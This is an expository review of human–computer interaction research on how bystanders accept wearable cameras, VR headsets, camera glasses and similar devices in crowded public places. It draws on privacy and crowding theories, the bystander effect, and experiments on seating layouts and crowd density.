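# Bystander Acceptance of AI Devices in Crowded Public Places: What Research on Wearable Cameras Predicts for AI Agents

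## What social acceptability means and how it is measured

People who use a camera, a headset or a talking assistant in a public place do so in front of others who had no say in it. In human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computing devices, social acceptability means how far a device's user and the people who see it in use judge that use to be fitting in a given setting. It became a public issue with Google Glass, a head-worn display with a camera that Google launched in 2013. Glass left the market in 2015 after wearers reported hostile reactions and attacks, as von Terzi (2024) recounts in *It Is Not Only About the User*, a dissertation on people present when someone else uses technology.

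The same question now applies to glasses with a built-in AI assistant, pendants that record all day, and robots that share the pavement with strangers. All of these devices have bystanders, people within range who neither use the device nor chose to be near it. The wearer is the person who has the device on and controls it.

### A term with several meanings

Nielsen (1994), in *Usability Engineering*, divided the acceptability of a computer system into a practical and a social part. The practical part covers cost, reliability and compatibility with other systems. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Tool use*, describe the social part as how well an interaction fits the norms and roles of its setting. For a long time researchers worked mostly on the practical part. When Koelle, Profita and colleagues (2018) organised a workshop on the social part, whose papers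 appeared as *#SociallyacceptableCHI*, they could point to few formal definitions and no agreed way to measure it. *Social Acceptability in HCI*, a review of 69 papers by Koelle, Ananthanarayan and Boll (2020), again found no established methods, along with an uneven choice of study types and shortcomings in the measures.

Definitions of social acceptability differ. Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues (2023), in *Working with XR in Public*, quote one under which an interface is acceptable if it suits or improves the user's self-image and outward image. This definition is mostly about the wearer's reputation. In the 2018 workshop volume, Valentin Schwind and colleagues draw on social psychology for a working definition under which an acceptable technology makes others more willing to include its user in their groups. This fits a party better than a station concourse, where people are not deciding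 whether to include each other in a group. The usage that the 2020 review found to be typical, "an absence of negative judgment", which von Terzi quotes from it, fits strangers better. A commuter who glances at a stranger's headset and goes back to a book has accepted it in this sense.

Social acceptability differs from adoption, which means that people take up a device and keep using it. The standard theory of adoption, the Technology Acceptance Model, predicts whether people intend to use a system from how useful and easy to use they expect it to be. The basic model leaves out bystanders. Researchers later added social influence, but Koelle, Olsson and colleagues (2019) argue in *What is (Un)Acceptable?* that the additions still overlooked how bystanders' negative reactions affect a user's decision to keep using a device or stop. Uhde and Hassenzahl (2021), in *Towards a Better Understanding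 of Social Acceptability*, find this model and related ones too rigid for the variety of social situations. Sales are therefore weak evidence that bystanders tolerate a device. Nearly everyone owns a phone, but a call on loudspeaker in a quiet train carriage still irritates other passengers.

Social acceptability is also distinct from what is right or lawful. Koelle and colleagues describe a scheme from the workshop that includes laws, regulations and moral standards among its five perspectives on acceptability. For bystanders, it is more useful to keep these separate, because people don't always disapprove of what is illegal or accept what is legal. A street photographer may annoy everyone in the picture without breaking any law, while a hidden microphone that nobody notices provokes no disapproval, though using it may be a crime.

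### User and observer

The user of a device and a bystander can disagree about whether its use is acceptable. Calkin Montero and colleagues (2010) distinguished the user's social acceptance, which is how comfortable the user feels, from the spectator's, which is whether the use looks normal or stands out. In *Performer vs. observer* (2018), Alallah, Neshati and colleagues reported two studies of people operating head-worn displays. The two judgments agreed in some respects and differed in others, so a wearer's comfort is a poor guide to a bystander's.

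Among strangers, the observer's judgment of a device matters more than the wearer's. The wearer has weighed the benefits and can take the device off. The bystander is exposed to the device without benefiting from it and, as von Terzi points out, often has no way to react to it or control it. There may also be sixty bystanders to one wearer in a full train carriage.

Von Terzi found no consistent terms in the literature for different kinds of bystanders. Some researchers classify them by whether they interact with the user, others by how attentively they watch. Von Terzi also uses Alan Dix and Corina Sas's distinction between witting bystanders, who understand that an interaction is going on, and unwitting ones, who do not. This distinction matters a good deal for hidden cameras. Acceptance is hard to measure among unwitting bystanders by any method, because they cannot object to a camera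 they have not noticed, and asking them about it makes them witting.

### Scales, interviews and observed behaviour

A common method is to show people a picture or video of someone using a device and ask them to rate statements about it. In *Virtual Reality on the Go?*, Schwind, Henze and colleagues (2018) showed 47 people photographs of a woman, a man or both wearing virtual-reality headsets in six settings. Participants rated eight statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements, adapted from a longer questionnaire by Halley Profita and colleagues, included "It looked awkward when this person was using the virtual reality glasses", "It was rude for this person to use the virtual reality glasses" and "I felt uncomfortable watching this person use the virtual reality glasses".

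Such ratings allow fine comparisons between pictures, but Koelle and colleagues caution that imagined scenarios can show only which of two variants does better, not whether either would be acceptable enough. The wording also limits the ratings. The eight statements cover how the use looked, how the rater felt about it and whether the device seemed useful, but none is about recording. One is about whether the rater would find the person distracting at a bus stop, although none of the six settings was a bus stop. That statement was presumably carried over unchanged from the earlier questionnaire.

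The WEAR scale (for Wearable Acceptability Range) is a more careful attempt at a standard. Its developer, Norene Kelly, describes its history in Koelle and colleagues' volume. Kelly wrote 97 candidate statements based on the literature and interviews, then cut them to 50 after comments from three experts. Samples of people then applied the statements to a Bluetooth headset, the Apple Watch and Google Glass. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together, reduced the list to 14. Eight of these concern what Kelly calls aspirational desires, such as "I could imagine aspiring to be like the wearer of such a device". The other six mostly concern social fears that the device is rude, raises privacy issues or lets its wearer take advantage of people.

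Kelly's scale has eight aspirational statements and six about fears, a balance better suited to designing accessories than to studying bystanders. Answers run from 1 to 6. If a device got the best score, 6, on every aspirational statement and the worst, 1, on every fear, its plain average would be (8 × 6 + 6 × 1) / 14, or about 3.9. That is above the midpoint of 3.5, so a device that everyone wanted and everyone feared would still be rated favourably.

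A later version of the scale covers bystanders' concerns even less. Changhyun Nam and Young-A Lee's 15-item extension, validated for smart clothing in 2020, has four statements on looks and none on privacy or recording. Jeelani and Prieto (2025), of the headset maker Magic Leap, applied it to six head-worn devices in *Using the Wearable Acceptability Range (WEAR) Scale to Rate Social Acceptability*. (They describe the original as a 50-item scale, which matches Kelly's intermediate draft.) Their 29 raters all came from a company developing augmented-reality technology. The Ray-Ban Meta, a pair of camera glasses, came first in every category, and they think this is probably because it looks so much like ordinary spectacles. That likeness also makes the camera hard for bystanders to spot. Jeelani and Prieto recommend adding questions on bystander privacy.

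Interviews can bring up objections that researchers did not anticipate when writing a questionnaire. Von Terzi interviewed 20 people about good and bad occasions on which they had watched someone else use technology. The occasions had to be memorable, so this method misses devices that people saw and forgot, and it cannot show how common a complaint is. Asking people on the spot relies less on memory. Biener and colleagues had participants work in a university cafeteria with a laptop alone, with augmented-reality glasses or with a virtual-reality headset, and collected 231 questionnaire responses from people nearby. They also asked whether these people had noticed the participant at all, which researchers cannot learn from picture studies. However, Koelle and colleagues warn that recruiting on the street may attract only people who already like the technology or who want to protest against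 it.

The remaining source of evidence is observed behaviour. *Head-mounted Displays, Smartphones, or Smartwatches?* (2021) combined ratings with video and group interviews, which two researchers coded under headings such as ignoring, distracting and abandoning. People wearing head-mounted displays rated the session as feeling somewhat normal, but they came across as acting abnormally. Observation does not depend on frank answers, but a stranger who walks past a camera without objecting may approve of it, may not have seen it, or may not want an argument. Crowding probably makes behaviour even harder to interpret. Nobody can step away in a packed carriage, so a researcher who counted the people who moved away would mistake a lack of room for tolerance.

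The methods sometimes agree. Biener and colleagues cite a comparison by Alallah's group in which online ratings of head-worn displays did not differ significantly from ratings in a busy public place. But according to Koelle and colleagues, adoption research shows that people's experience of a product often differs from what they had predicted. Because there is no common scale, comparing ratings within one study is more reliable than comparing scores from two studies.

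### What a bystander can see of a device

Bystanders can react only to what they notice, and devices vary widely in how much they give away.

| Device | Is its presence obvious? | Can a bystander tell that it is recording? | Who is there to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Yes | Often, from the way the user holds and points it | The user |
| Fixed camera | Sometimes, from a housing or a sign | Rarely | Usually nobody |
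| Headset | Yes | Rarely; many use cameras just to track movement | The wearer, who may not see the bystander |
| Camera glasses | Barely | Only from a recording indicator, if it works and the bystander knows it | The wearer |
| Always-on recorder | Often not; it may pass for a badge or jewellery | Hardly; it has no separate gesture for recording | The wearer |
| Robot | Yes | Rarely; its sensors run whenever it moves | Often nobody nearby |

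A recording indicator is a light, sound or display meant to tell bystanders that a device is recording. Camera glasses need one because little else about them reveals the camera. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) defines smart glasses by five traits, including an ordinary spectacle frame, built-in sensors and a design for everyday wear in public. A display is optional. Koelle, Wallbaum and colleagues (2019) describe how the shape of always-on body-worn cameras keeps bystanders from working out whether they are in the shot. Goodman (2019) cites a finding that people assume head-worn displays, unlike other wearables, are constantly recording. Bystanders may therefore object to a headset that is not recording but not to camera glasses that are.

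### Systems that observe, record and infer, or act

AI systems of any shape can also be classed by what they do with bystanders. Some only observe. They detect a person, respond in the moment, and keep nothing about the person afterwards. The simplest example is a sensor that stops a door from closing on someone. Other systems record and infer. They store images or sound, or use them to work out a person's name, mood or health, whether or not they keep the footage. A third group acts, by choosing and taking steps that affect the people around. A delivery robot acts when it takes the middle of the pavement. AI agents also belong to this group. They are systems that pursue a task by choosing and taking steps themselves, in software or through a machine, such as contacting a stranger on a user's behalf. Many systems do all of this at once, so it makes sense to class each by the most far-reaching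 thing it does to a bystander. A software update can move a device from one class to another without any change that a bystander could see.

Some questionnaires already separate observing from inferring. *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020) asked sighted people whether they would mind a blind user's camera detecting their presence and distance. It asked separately about the camera recognising them by name, both when they knew the user and when they did not. Devices that act need different measures again. In the 2018 workshop volume, Kelly argues that acceptance of driverless cars has little to do with aspiration or self-image and much to do with safety, security and risk, so a WEAR score for a robot would mean very little.

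### Density, crowding and public places

Social density is the number of people per unit of area. Ten people in a lift of 4 square metres make 2.5 per square metre, while the same ten in a waiting hall of 400 square metres make 0.025. Crowding is the discomfort of feeling that too many people are too close. Density does not always cause it. Fans at a concert can stand as tightly as commuters on a delayed train and enjoy it. A researcher can measure density from a photograph, but has to ask people whether they feel crowded.

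Whether a place is public is separate from how crowded it is. "Public" describes who may enter and whether those present are likely to be strangers. A station platform is still public when it is nearly empty at midnight, and a family party can fill a private living room. *Influence of Interactivity and Social Environments on User Experience and Social Acceptability* (Vergari, Kojić and colleagues, 2021) lists the number of surrounding people as one of several characteristics of a social environment.

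Many experiments vary the setting without separately controlling how crowded it is. Schwind and colleagues used six settings, including a metro, a café and a living room. These differ in how full they tend to be, whether the people know one another, and whether anyone expects conversation. Any of these differences could explain a gap in ratings between the metro and the living room. To isolate the effect of a crowd, an experimenter would have to keep the place and the company the same and change only how full the place is.

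## Why a crowd could raise or lower tolerance

Theories of how strangers behave in public give reasons to expect that crowding alone could make bystanders either more or less tolerant of a wearable camera. Most of these theories are older than wearable cameras, so applying them to the cameras takes an extra step of reasoning.

### The habit of looking away

In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described how strangers pass each other on a pavement. Each looks at the other until they are about eight feet (2.4 metres) apart, then looks down as the other goes by. Goffman called this civil inattention. The glance acknowledges the other person, and looking away shows that the person "does not constitute a target of special curiosity or design" (quoted in *Civil inattention*, 2023). Staring at someone breaks this rule, and so does treating them as if they were not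 there.

The rule against paying attention to strangers takes more effort to follow at close quarters. Hirschauer (2005), in *On Doing Being a Stranger*, analysed lift rides because they stretch a one-second encounter to about twenty seconds, during which riders avoid contact and pretend to be preoccupied. Bergmann and Peräkylä (2024), in *The social organization of (in-)attention*, describe passengers squeezed into a lift who turn to the wall, look at the ceiling or watch the floor indicator. Bergmann and Peräkylä connect this habit with Georg Simmel's 1903 argument that city dwellers meet so many stimuli that they stop responding to them.

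If that is right, people in a more crowded place give less attention to any one stranger and expect to receive less. A device should then draw fewer looks and remarks per person on a busy platform than on a quiet one.

Attempts to measure civil inattention have mostly supported it. Cary photographed passers-by on a campus in 1978 and saw no distinct head movements, but the equipment was poor. Zuckerman and colleagues found in 1983 that most lift passengers looked at an experimenter once or twice, with a median glance of 0.35 seconds. For the 2023 study, a woman walked a set route through a city centre in ordinary clothes, in a face-covering sun hat with dark glasses, or in an abaya and niqab. Passers-by broke civil inattention about ten times as often when her outfit was conspicuous. People who look unusual therefore receive less civil inattention, and so may people wearing headsets, which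 also hide the face. Camera glasses probably would not have this effect.

The woman also wore a hidden camera on her chest, which the researchers used to measure the looks and thought passers-by were unlikely to detect. Someone who politely limits a glance to a third of a second has little chance of noticing a lens, so people who seem to tolerate a small camera may simply not have seen it.

Civil inattention is also mutual. A wearer can look away while the camera keeps recording, and a bystander who realises this has less reason to ignore the wearer in return.

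### One face among many

A crowd could also raise tolerance because hardly anyone in it is the person the wearer is interested in. If the wearer films one bystander at random, each person's chance of being filmed is 50% with two bystanders present and under 2% with sixty.

A crowd makes each person less likely to be noticed by a human observer, who can only attend to a few faces at a time. It offers less protection from a camera, because a wide shot of a platform takes in everyone who is not behind someone else, and software can go through the faces later. A crowd should therefore reassure bystanders who imagine a curious wearer looking at them, but do little to reassure those who imagine a searchable recording.

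### Too close for comfort

The best-known reason to expect less tolerance in a crowd comes from *The Hidden Dimension* (Hall, 1966). Hall, an anthropologist, divided the space around a person into four zones, based on what people can sense of each other at each distance.

| Zone | Distance | What one person can sense of another |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 18 inches (46 cm) | Body heat and breath; the face looks enlarged or distorted |
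| Personal | 18 inches to 4 feet (1.2 m) | Small wrinkles, stains on teeth; within reach of a hand |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet (3.7 m) | Hair, skin texture and clothes; no touch without special effort |
| Public | Over 12 feet | The whole figure, without the fine details of skin and eyes |

At 2.5 people per square metre, as in the full lift, people spread evenly on a grid stand about 63 centimetres apart from centre to centre, well inside personal distance. At five per square metre, the distance shrinks to 45 centimetres and everyone is in someone's intimate zone. In the waiting hall, they would be more than 6 metres apart, at public distance. On Hall's account, tolerance should fall as a room fills and strangers with cameras move from the public zone into the personal one.

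Hall's own observations qualify this prediction. He wrote that riders on packed subways make intimate space less intimate by keeping still, tensing any muscle that touches a stranger, and staring into the distance. If these defences work, people in a full carriage may mind a nearby device less than its distance alone suggests. But the defences depend on riders not looking at one another, and camera glasses film whatever the wearer faces, which in a packed carriage almost always includes someone's face.

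Hall called these figures a first approximation and warned that they did not represent even Americans in general. His subjects were mostly healthy, middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States, many of them in business and the professions. The zones also follow the limits of human senses. A good lens can pick up details from across a room that the eye misses, so distance is a better guide to how intrusive a camera feels than to what it captures.

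### Control over access

In *The Environment and Social Behavior* (1975), the psychologist Irwin Altman treated privacy as selective control of access to oneself, and gave that control more weight than physical distance. People want more contact at some times and less at others, and they adjust it by "opening and closing boundaries", as Altman put it in a comment on close relationships reproduced by the Association for Psychological Science. On this account, people feel crowded when they get more contact than they want and cannot reduce it.

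The effects of crowding can continue after people leave the crowded place. Andrew Baum and Stuart Valins reported in 1977 that students who lived in crowded shared accommodation spent more time in their bedrooms, looked for friends elsewhere, and sat further from strangers in waiting rooms.

A bystander can close the boundary by turning away, stepping out of the shot or changing carriage. The more a crowd blocks these moves, the more it should lower tolerance. Altman's theory therefore implies that people in a packed lift, who have to wait for the doors, will mind a camera more than people in an equally packed street market, who can slip down a side street. Hall's distances give no reason for the two groups to react differently.

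Altman's account does not imply that empty places protect bystanders, either. A lone passenger facing a wearer has plenty of room to move away but no crowd to hide in. Moving away also gives less control when there is a camera, because it does not erase what has already been recorded.

### The norms of the setting

On the theory of contextual integrity, density by itself should make no difference. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory partly because older accounts of privacy dealt badly with surveillance in public places. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that gathering information in public can violate privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting. Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, lists what such a norm specifies:

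- the type of information
- the people involved, namely the sender, the recipient and the person whom the information is about
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent

Nissenbaum's example is a road toll. A collector who took cash might briefly remember a car's colour and how many people were in it. An electronic tag sends the vehicle's identity to a permanent central database, which many others can consult. The driver is in public in both cases, but the type of information, its recipients and the terms on which it is shared have changed.

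The number of people present is not on the list. A platform presumably has the same norms when it is busy at eight in the morning as when it is quieter at eleven at night, so a passenger should find a camera equally acceptable at both times. Density matters only when the norms change with it. When a street fills with marchers, a picture of who is there starts to convey political views. Spectators filling a stadium for a match, however, expect cameras to sweep the stands.

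*The danger of contextual integrity* calls Nissenbaum's theory a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. That popularity is little evidence that it predicts bystanders' reactions well. Nissenbaum offered it as a model for judging flows of information and explaining why some cause an outcry. She concedes that it favours existing practice and that newer settings are harder to analyse. This makes it difficult to apply to AI glasses, since few norms for them have had time to settle.

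The explanation based on norms is also hard to disprove. If ratings fell as a carriage filled up, a defender could always reply that full and empty carriages have different norms. To test the explanation fairly, researchers would have to ask people what is normal in full and empty carriages, separately from asking whether they mind the camera.

### Minding without objecting

How much people mind a device and whether they say so are different things. The standard research on silence in groups began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. John Darley and Bibb Latané then staged emergencies and found that a person was less likely to help when others were present. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. (A bystander in this research is a witness to an emergency,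 with or without a device nearby.)

Darley and Latané's explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness feels less obliged to act because others could. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026) lists further explanations, including fear of embarrassment and pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. For cameras, diffusion of responsibility predicts that each person in a crowd will object less often, even if they mind as much as they would alone. Pluralistic ignorance could also make them find the camera less objectionable. The same paper cites research in which people judged milder violence less serious when more passengers were present.

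The bystander effect has held up only partly outside the laboratory. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies that found the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse there. The most direct field evidence comes from *Would I be Helped?*, in which Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded 219 surveillance videos of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of the conflicts, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help the victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by 1.1.

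The cameras covered city centres with many bars, so some of the witnesses had probably been drinking. That may matter, because *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* reports that people who had drunk alcohol helped faster when others were present. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* found that the presence of others discouraged intervention in some studies and encouraged it in others.

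People can also consider a bystander less responsible without being much less willing to act themselves. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,558 people read about an assault seen by one witness or by several. Those who read about several witnesses rated the bystander less responsible, at 5.14 on average against 5.45, but their stated willingness to confront the attacker or call the police barely differed. However, they were responding to a written scenario, so they did not risk the embarrassment of acting in front of others.

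Being filmed by a stranger's glasses is rarely a dangerous emergency, so the ordinary bystander effect seems more likely to apply than its reversal. The comparison is imperfect because a person being filmed, unlike a witness to a fight, is personally affected and has their own reason to speak up. But if one passenger gets the wearer to stop filming, everyone benefits, so each has a reason to leave the awkward request to someone else.

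### The chance that somebody objects

Even if people in a crowd each object less often, a wearer may meet more objections there. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone who notices a device has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the rest. The chance that a given person stays silent is 0.95, so the chance of at least one objection among n people is:

1 − 0.95^n

If each person nearby has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection is about 10% with 2 people and about 95% with 60. If being in a crowd makes each person ten times less likely to object, the individual chance falls to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one objection among 60 people is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26%. The wearer is still more than twice as likely to hear an objection in the crowd as in the group of two. To reduce the risk to 10%, the individual chance would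 have to fall to about 0.17%, roughly a thirtieth of its starting value.

A crowd can therefore make individual bystanders more tolerant and also raise the chance of a conflict. Latané made the same point about emergencies when he wrote of "a purely mechanical potential for getting more help with more people" (quoted by Philpot and colleagues).

Their videos allow a rough check on how independently bystanders act. On average, 3.76 of 16.29 bystanders intervened, or about 23%. If each had acted independently at that rate, every extra bystander would have multiplied the odds of help by at least 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3. The actual figure was 1.1, so extra bystanders raised the odds, but by less than independence implies. The gap could arise because each person is less willing to intervene in a larger group, but differences between the incidents would also explain it.

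For wearable cameras, the n in the formula should count only people who notice the device. If only eight of the 60 people in a carriage are near enough to see a pair of camera glasses, an individual chance of 5% gives about 34% instead of 95%. The formula also doesn't account for people copying each other. One complaint may encourage others, or everyone may take the general silence as approval. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* describes research on public violence in which bystanders calmed aggression more successfully when the group was larger and its members coordinated.

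If each passenger has a 0.5% chance of complaining, a carriage of 60 will have no complaints about 74% of the time, even if half the passengers are privately annoyed. Studies that count complaints and studies that ask people how they feel can therefore produce different results and both be correct.

The theories make different enough predictions for evidence to tell them apart:

| Theory | Prediction as a place fills up | Observation that would count against it |
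|---|---|---|
| Civil inattention | Each person looks and remarks less, if the wearer seems ordinary | More or longer looks per person at an ordinary-looking wearer |
| One face among many | Each person worries less about being singled out | Equal worry in a pair and in a crowd, among people who think the wearer films one person at a time |
| Personal distance | Tolerance falls as strangers come within about four feet | The same ratings at two feet and at ten, with all else equal |
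| Privacy as control over access | Tolerance falls where the crowd blocks ways of avoiding the device | Equal tolerance at the same density with and without a way out |
| Contextual integrity | No change unless the norms of the setting change | A change in tolerance while people report the same norms |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Fewer objections per person, even if people mind as much | A steady or rising rate of objection per person, among people who mind equally |

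## Experiments that vary the setting and the people present

An experiment that varied the number of passengers in one train carriage while one of them wore a camera would test most of these predictions. Published experiments come close to this design, but researchers have changed the place, seating or companions along with the number of people. They have also asked mostly about headsets and hand gestures, and seldom about recording.

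### From a park to a Christmas market

Vergari and colleagues came closest to varying a crowd on purpose. The COVID-19 pandemic kept them out of real public places, so they brought 28 people aged 21 to 31 into a laboratory, one at a time, and showed them 360-degree videos through a virtual-reality headset. The videos showed a park in Dubai with one person in the distance, the Arch of Peace in Milan with a few, an arch in Paris with a few people close by, and a Christmas market in Vienna with many.

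After some seconds a virtual headset appeared in the scene. When the participant pulled it on, the street gave way to a game, though its sounds carried on in the background. Each participant went through every scene twice, once with a game that needed only pointing and once with a game of grabbing and dodging. After each round they rated eleven statements about using virtual reality there, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings for the emptiest and the fullest scene:

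| What participants rated (higher means more acceptable) | One distant person | Many close people |
|---|---|---|
| Using virtual reality in public at all | 5.93 | 4.32 |
| Making the movements that the game needs | 5.57 | 4.48 |
| Being cut off from the people around | 5.48 | 4.95 |
| Privacy | 5.57 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.89 | 3.13 |

All five ratings were significantly lower in the Christmas market, and safety fell the most, by almost 1.8 points. Switching from the pointing game to the dodging game lowered the safety rating by only about 0.3 points.

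These ratings come from users, so they show where people would be willing to wear a headset, but not what the people around them would accept. The privacy rating covers the wearer's worry that onlookers will record them, which is the reverse of a bystander's worry about camera glasses. The paper reports higher privacy concerns in the park in its results section, but deeper concerns in the crowd in its discussion. Since a higher score means more acceptable, the discussion fits the numbers.

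The larger difficulty is that every scene was in a different city. A Christmas market is noisy and full of people standing about, and a park has room to swing an arm, so the place could explain part of any drop in the ratings. The scenes also differed in how close people were as well as how many were present. Closeness stayed roughly the same in only two comparisons, one distant person against a few and a few close people against many. The general acceptability of virtual reality in public fell sharply in the first, and the rating for movements showed one of its larger drops in the second. The number of people may therefore affect the ratings, though the city changed in these comparisons too.

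Vergari and colleagues attribute the lower safety ratings more to how close other people were than to how many were present. The ratings fell mainly between the distant and the close scenes, and a player who cannot see the room may hit someone standing nearby. People wearing camera glasses can see where they are going, so this effect, the largest in the experiment, would probably be smaller for them.

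Two earlier experiments that Vergari and colleagues cite kept the place the same. Andrea Bönsch's group found that people in a room with projected virtual characters let a single character come closer than a group of three, so number alone can change how much space people want. Christian Mai's group had people use virtual reality in an empty room, among others with a barrier, and among others without one. Participants tended to be comfortable in all three conditions, and those with spectators felt uneasy only in the first few minutes.

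Eghbali, Väänänen and Jokela (2019), in *Social Acceptability of Virtual Reality in Public Spaces*, questioned bystanders as well as users. Ten people played a virtual-reality game in a university restaurant, and 30 spectators watched a research assistant play it. The two groups rated matching statements, with users rating whether wearing the headset felt rude and spectators rating whether it was rude of the person to wear it. According to Vergari and colleagues' summary, the headset neither annoyed the spectators nor made them uncomfortable. But the moderator approached only passers-by who had shown some interest in the player, which probably left out anyone who had hurried past in irritation. The study also took place on busy weekdays, so the results can't be compared with reactions in a quiet restaurant.

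### Carriages and cafés

Schwind and colleagues asked 47 raters, most of them German, how acceptable it was to wear a virtual-reality headset in different settings. The raters judged it acceptable in the metro, on a train and in bed, slightly inappropriate in a car, and out of place in a café or a living room. Headcount alone did not determine these ratings, since the headset was more acceptable in the metro than in a living room. On seven of the eight statements, the setting had a stronger statistical effect than who was wearing the headset. The exception was the statement about how distracting the wearer would be.

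The raters' comments suggest why. One wrote that in a restaurant "you are supposed to pass the time together". Another called the headset rude in a living room because it shut other people out, though some thought it would be fine there if everyone joined in. On trains and in the metro, raters saw it as another way to keep occupied during the journey, like the films that airlines show. Schwind and colleagues conclude that a headset offends where people expect conversation, because the wearer has withdrawn from it. They suspect that sitting face to face creates that expectation.

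This reading fits both civil inattention and the idea that each setting has its own norms, and the photographs can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The pictures also centred on the same man and woman throughout, and looking at a photograph doesn't reproduce the feeling of being in a full carriage. The experiment therefore shows that device use can be acceptable in a typically crowded place, but not how acceptance changes as the place fills.

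None of the comments mentioned worries about cameras. Schwind and colleagues attribute this to the headset itself, since someone immersed in virtual reality is plainly not engaging with the people around them. That explanation limits how far the metro result applies to other devices. People wearing camera glasses look at other passengers, and the camera points where they look. A headset that films the room and shows it to the wearer falls between these two cases, and bystanders may not realise that it does this.

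Conversation may even have the opposite effect on how bystanders feel about recording. A friend across a café table can ask the wearer to take the glasses off, and the wearer has a reason to agree that they don't have with a stranger on the metro. If that matters to bystanders, they could mind camera glasses more in the same places where they mind headsets less.

### Who sits where

Varying the seating allows a finer test, because a researcher can add a neighbour or turn a seat around without changing the rest of the vehicle. In *Surveying the Social Comfort of Body, Device, and Environment-Based Augmented Reality Interactions*, Medeiros, Dubus and colleagues (2023) filmed a person in augmented-reality glasses against a green screen and placed the footage in computer-generated trains, buses and planes. Their 75 clips covered seven seating layouts and twelve ways of controlling the glasses,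 from tapping a ring to waving a controller in the air. In an online survey, 131 people rated how comfortable they would be doing each action as a passenger and seeing another passenger do it, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Layout | People near the wearer | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Single seats, one behind another | Nobody beside or opposite | 4.78 |
| Rows of several seats | At least one neighbour | 4.38 |
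| Single facing seats with a table | One passenger opposite | 4.37 |
| Several facing seats with a table | Neighbours and passengers opposite | 4.32 |
| Single facing seats, no table | One passenger opposite | 4.26 |
| Several facing seats, no table | Neighbours and passengers opposite | 4.20 |
| Several facing seats, far apart | Neighbours and passengers across a wide gap | 4.11 |

The averages combine the two kinds of rating and cover the nine actions that are possible in every layout. Single seats had a significantly higher average than every other arrangement. Medeiros and colleagues emphasise whether someone sits opposite, because the two layouts with nobody opposite had the highest averages.

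The table also shows that extra neighbours mattered little once somebody sat opposite. Adding them lowered the average by 0.05 where the seats had a table and by 0.06 where they did not, and neither difference was statistically significant. In forward-facing seats, going from no neighbour to at least one lowered the average by 0.40, and putting one passenger opposite, across a table, had almost the same effect. The first person near enough to watch seems to account for most of the discomfort, with further people adding little.

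The result for the layout with the wide gap is hard to explain by distance. On Hall's account, moving the passengers opposite further away should help, but this layout had the lowest average score, significantly below every other layout except the closer facing seats without a table. One possible reason is that people across an aisle see the wearer's whole body, while those at a shared table see only the upper half. Another is that the gap makes room for standing passengers, as on underground trains, and respondents may have pictured it full. Medeiros and colleagues showed each layout in one image with empty seats and another with people in them, but they did not vary how many passengers stood.

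The wearer's gesture affected comfort more than the seating layout did. Average comfort ranged from 3.73 for waving a controller in mid-air to 5.06 for touching a smartwatch. That difference of 1.33 points was twice the 0.67 between the best and worst layouts. A discreet gesture in a bad layout can therefore score higher than a conspicuous one in a good layout. Respondents gave the smartwatch an average of about 5 even in the facing layouts.

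Real passengers may be less tolerant. Of the 156 people who answered, the researchers dropped the 25 who had never used augmented reality because they judged that these people could not assess it properly. Many passengers on an actual train would never have used it either. The survey also left out recording. Medeiros and colleagues list privacy-invasive sensing among the factors likely to affect how passengers see these glasses, but set it aside to concentrate on gestures.

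### People who pass and people who stay

Asking about "other people" hides differences in who they are and how long they are there. In *Usable gestures for mobile interfaces* (2010), Julie Rico and Stephen Brewster drew on Goffman's work and treated place and audience as separate questions. They showed 55 people from 15 countries videos of 18 gestures for controlling a phone, such as tapping the nose or shaking the device. For each gesture, participants picked the places and audiences, including family, colleagues and strangers, where they would be willing to use it. Place and audience both significantly affected their willingness to use the gestures.

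These audiences differ in their relationship to the user, but their size is not specified. Someone who ticks "strangers" may be thinking of one person at a bus stop or of a full platform. The result supports the view that who is watching matters, but it cannot show whether the number of people watching does.

*Evaluating the Social Acceptability of Multimodal Mobile Interactions* (Rico, 2010) describes a follow-up in which 11 people made eight gestures in a private room and on the street, in three sessions about a week apart. Eight of the 11 felt less comfortable on the street. Eight also described the later sessions as more comfortable, mostly because the first had gone well, and the change came mainly in the second session. A single rating of an unfamiliar device may therefore overstate the embarrassment its users would feel after a week. The participants' comfort doesn't show whether bystanders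 would get used to a device as quickly.

A study of commuters suggests that the length of exposure matters too. In *Multimodal Mobile Interactions*, Williamson, Crossan and Brewster (2011) gave seven people wristbands with motion sensors, which let them browse news by turning or shaking their wrists while a synthetic voice read the stories through earphones. Each person used the system for at least five sessions while commuting. They made an average of 10.0 gestures a minute while walking and 4.9 on public transport. This surprised the researchers, because a seated passenger has more idle time than someone walking.

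The participants explained that a pedestrian catches only a glimpse of them, while a fellow passenger can watch for the whole ride. They had not foreseen this before the study. Williamson and colleagues call the two kinds of onlooker transitory and sustained spectators. A few sustained spectators can do more looking in total than many transitory ones. If 300 pedestrians each look at someone for two seconds, and ten bus passengers each watch that person for twenty minutes, the passengers do twenty times as much looking.

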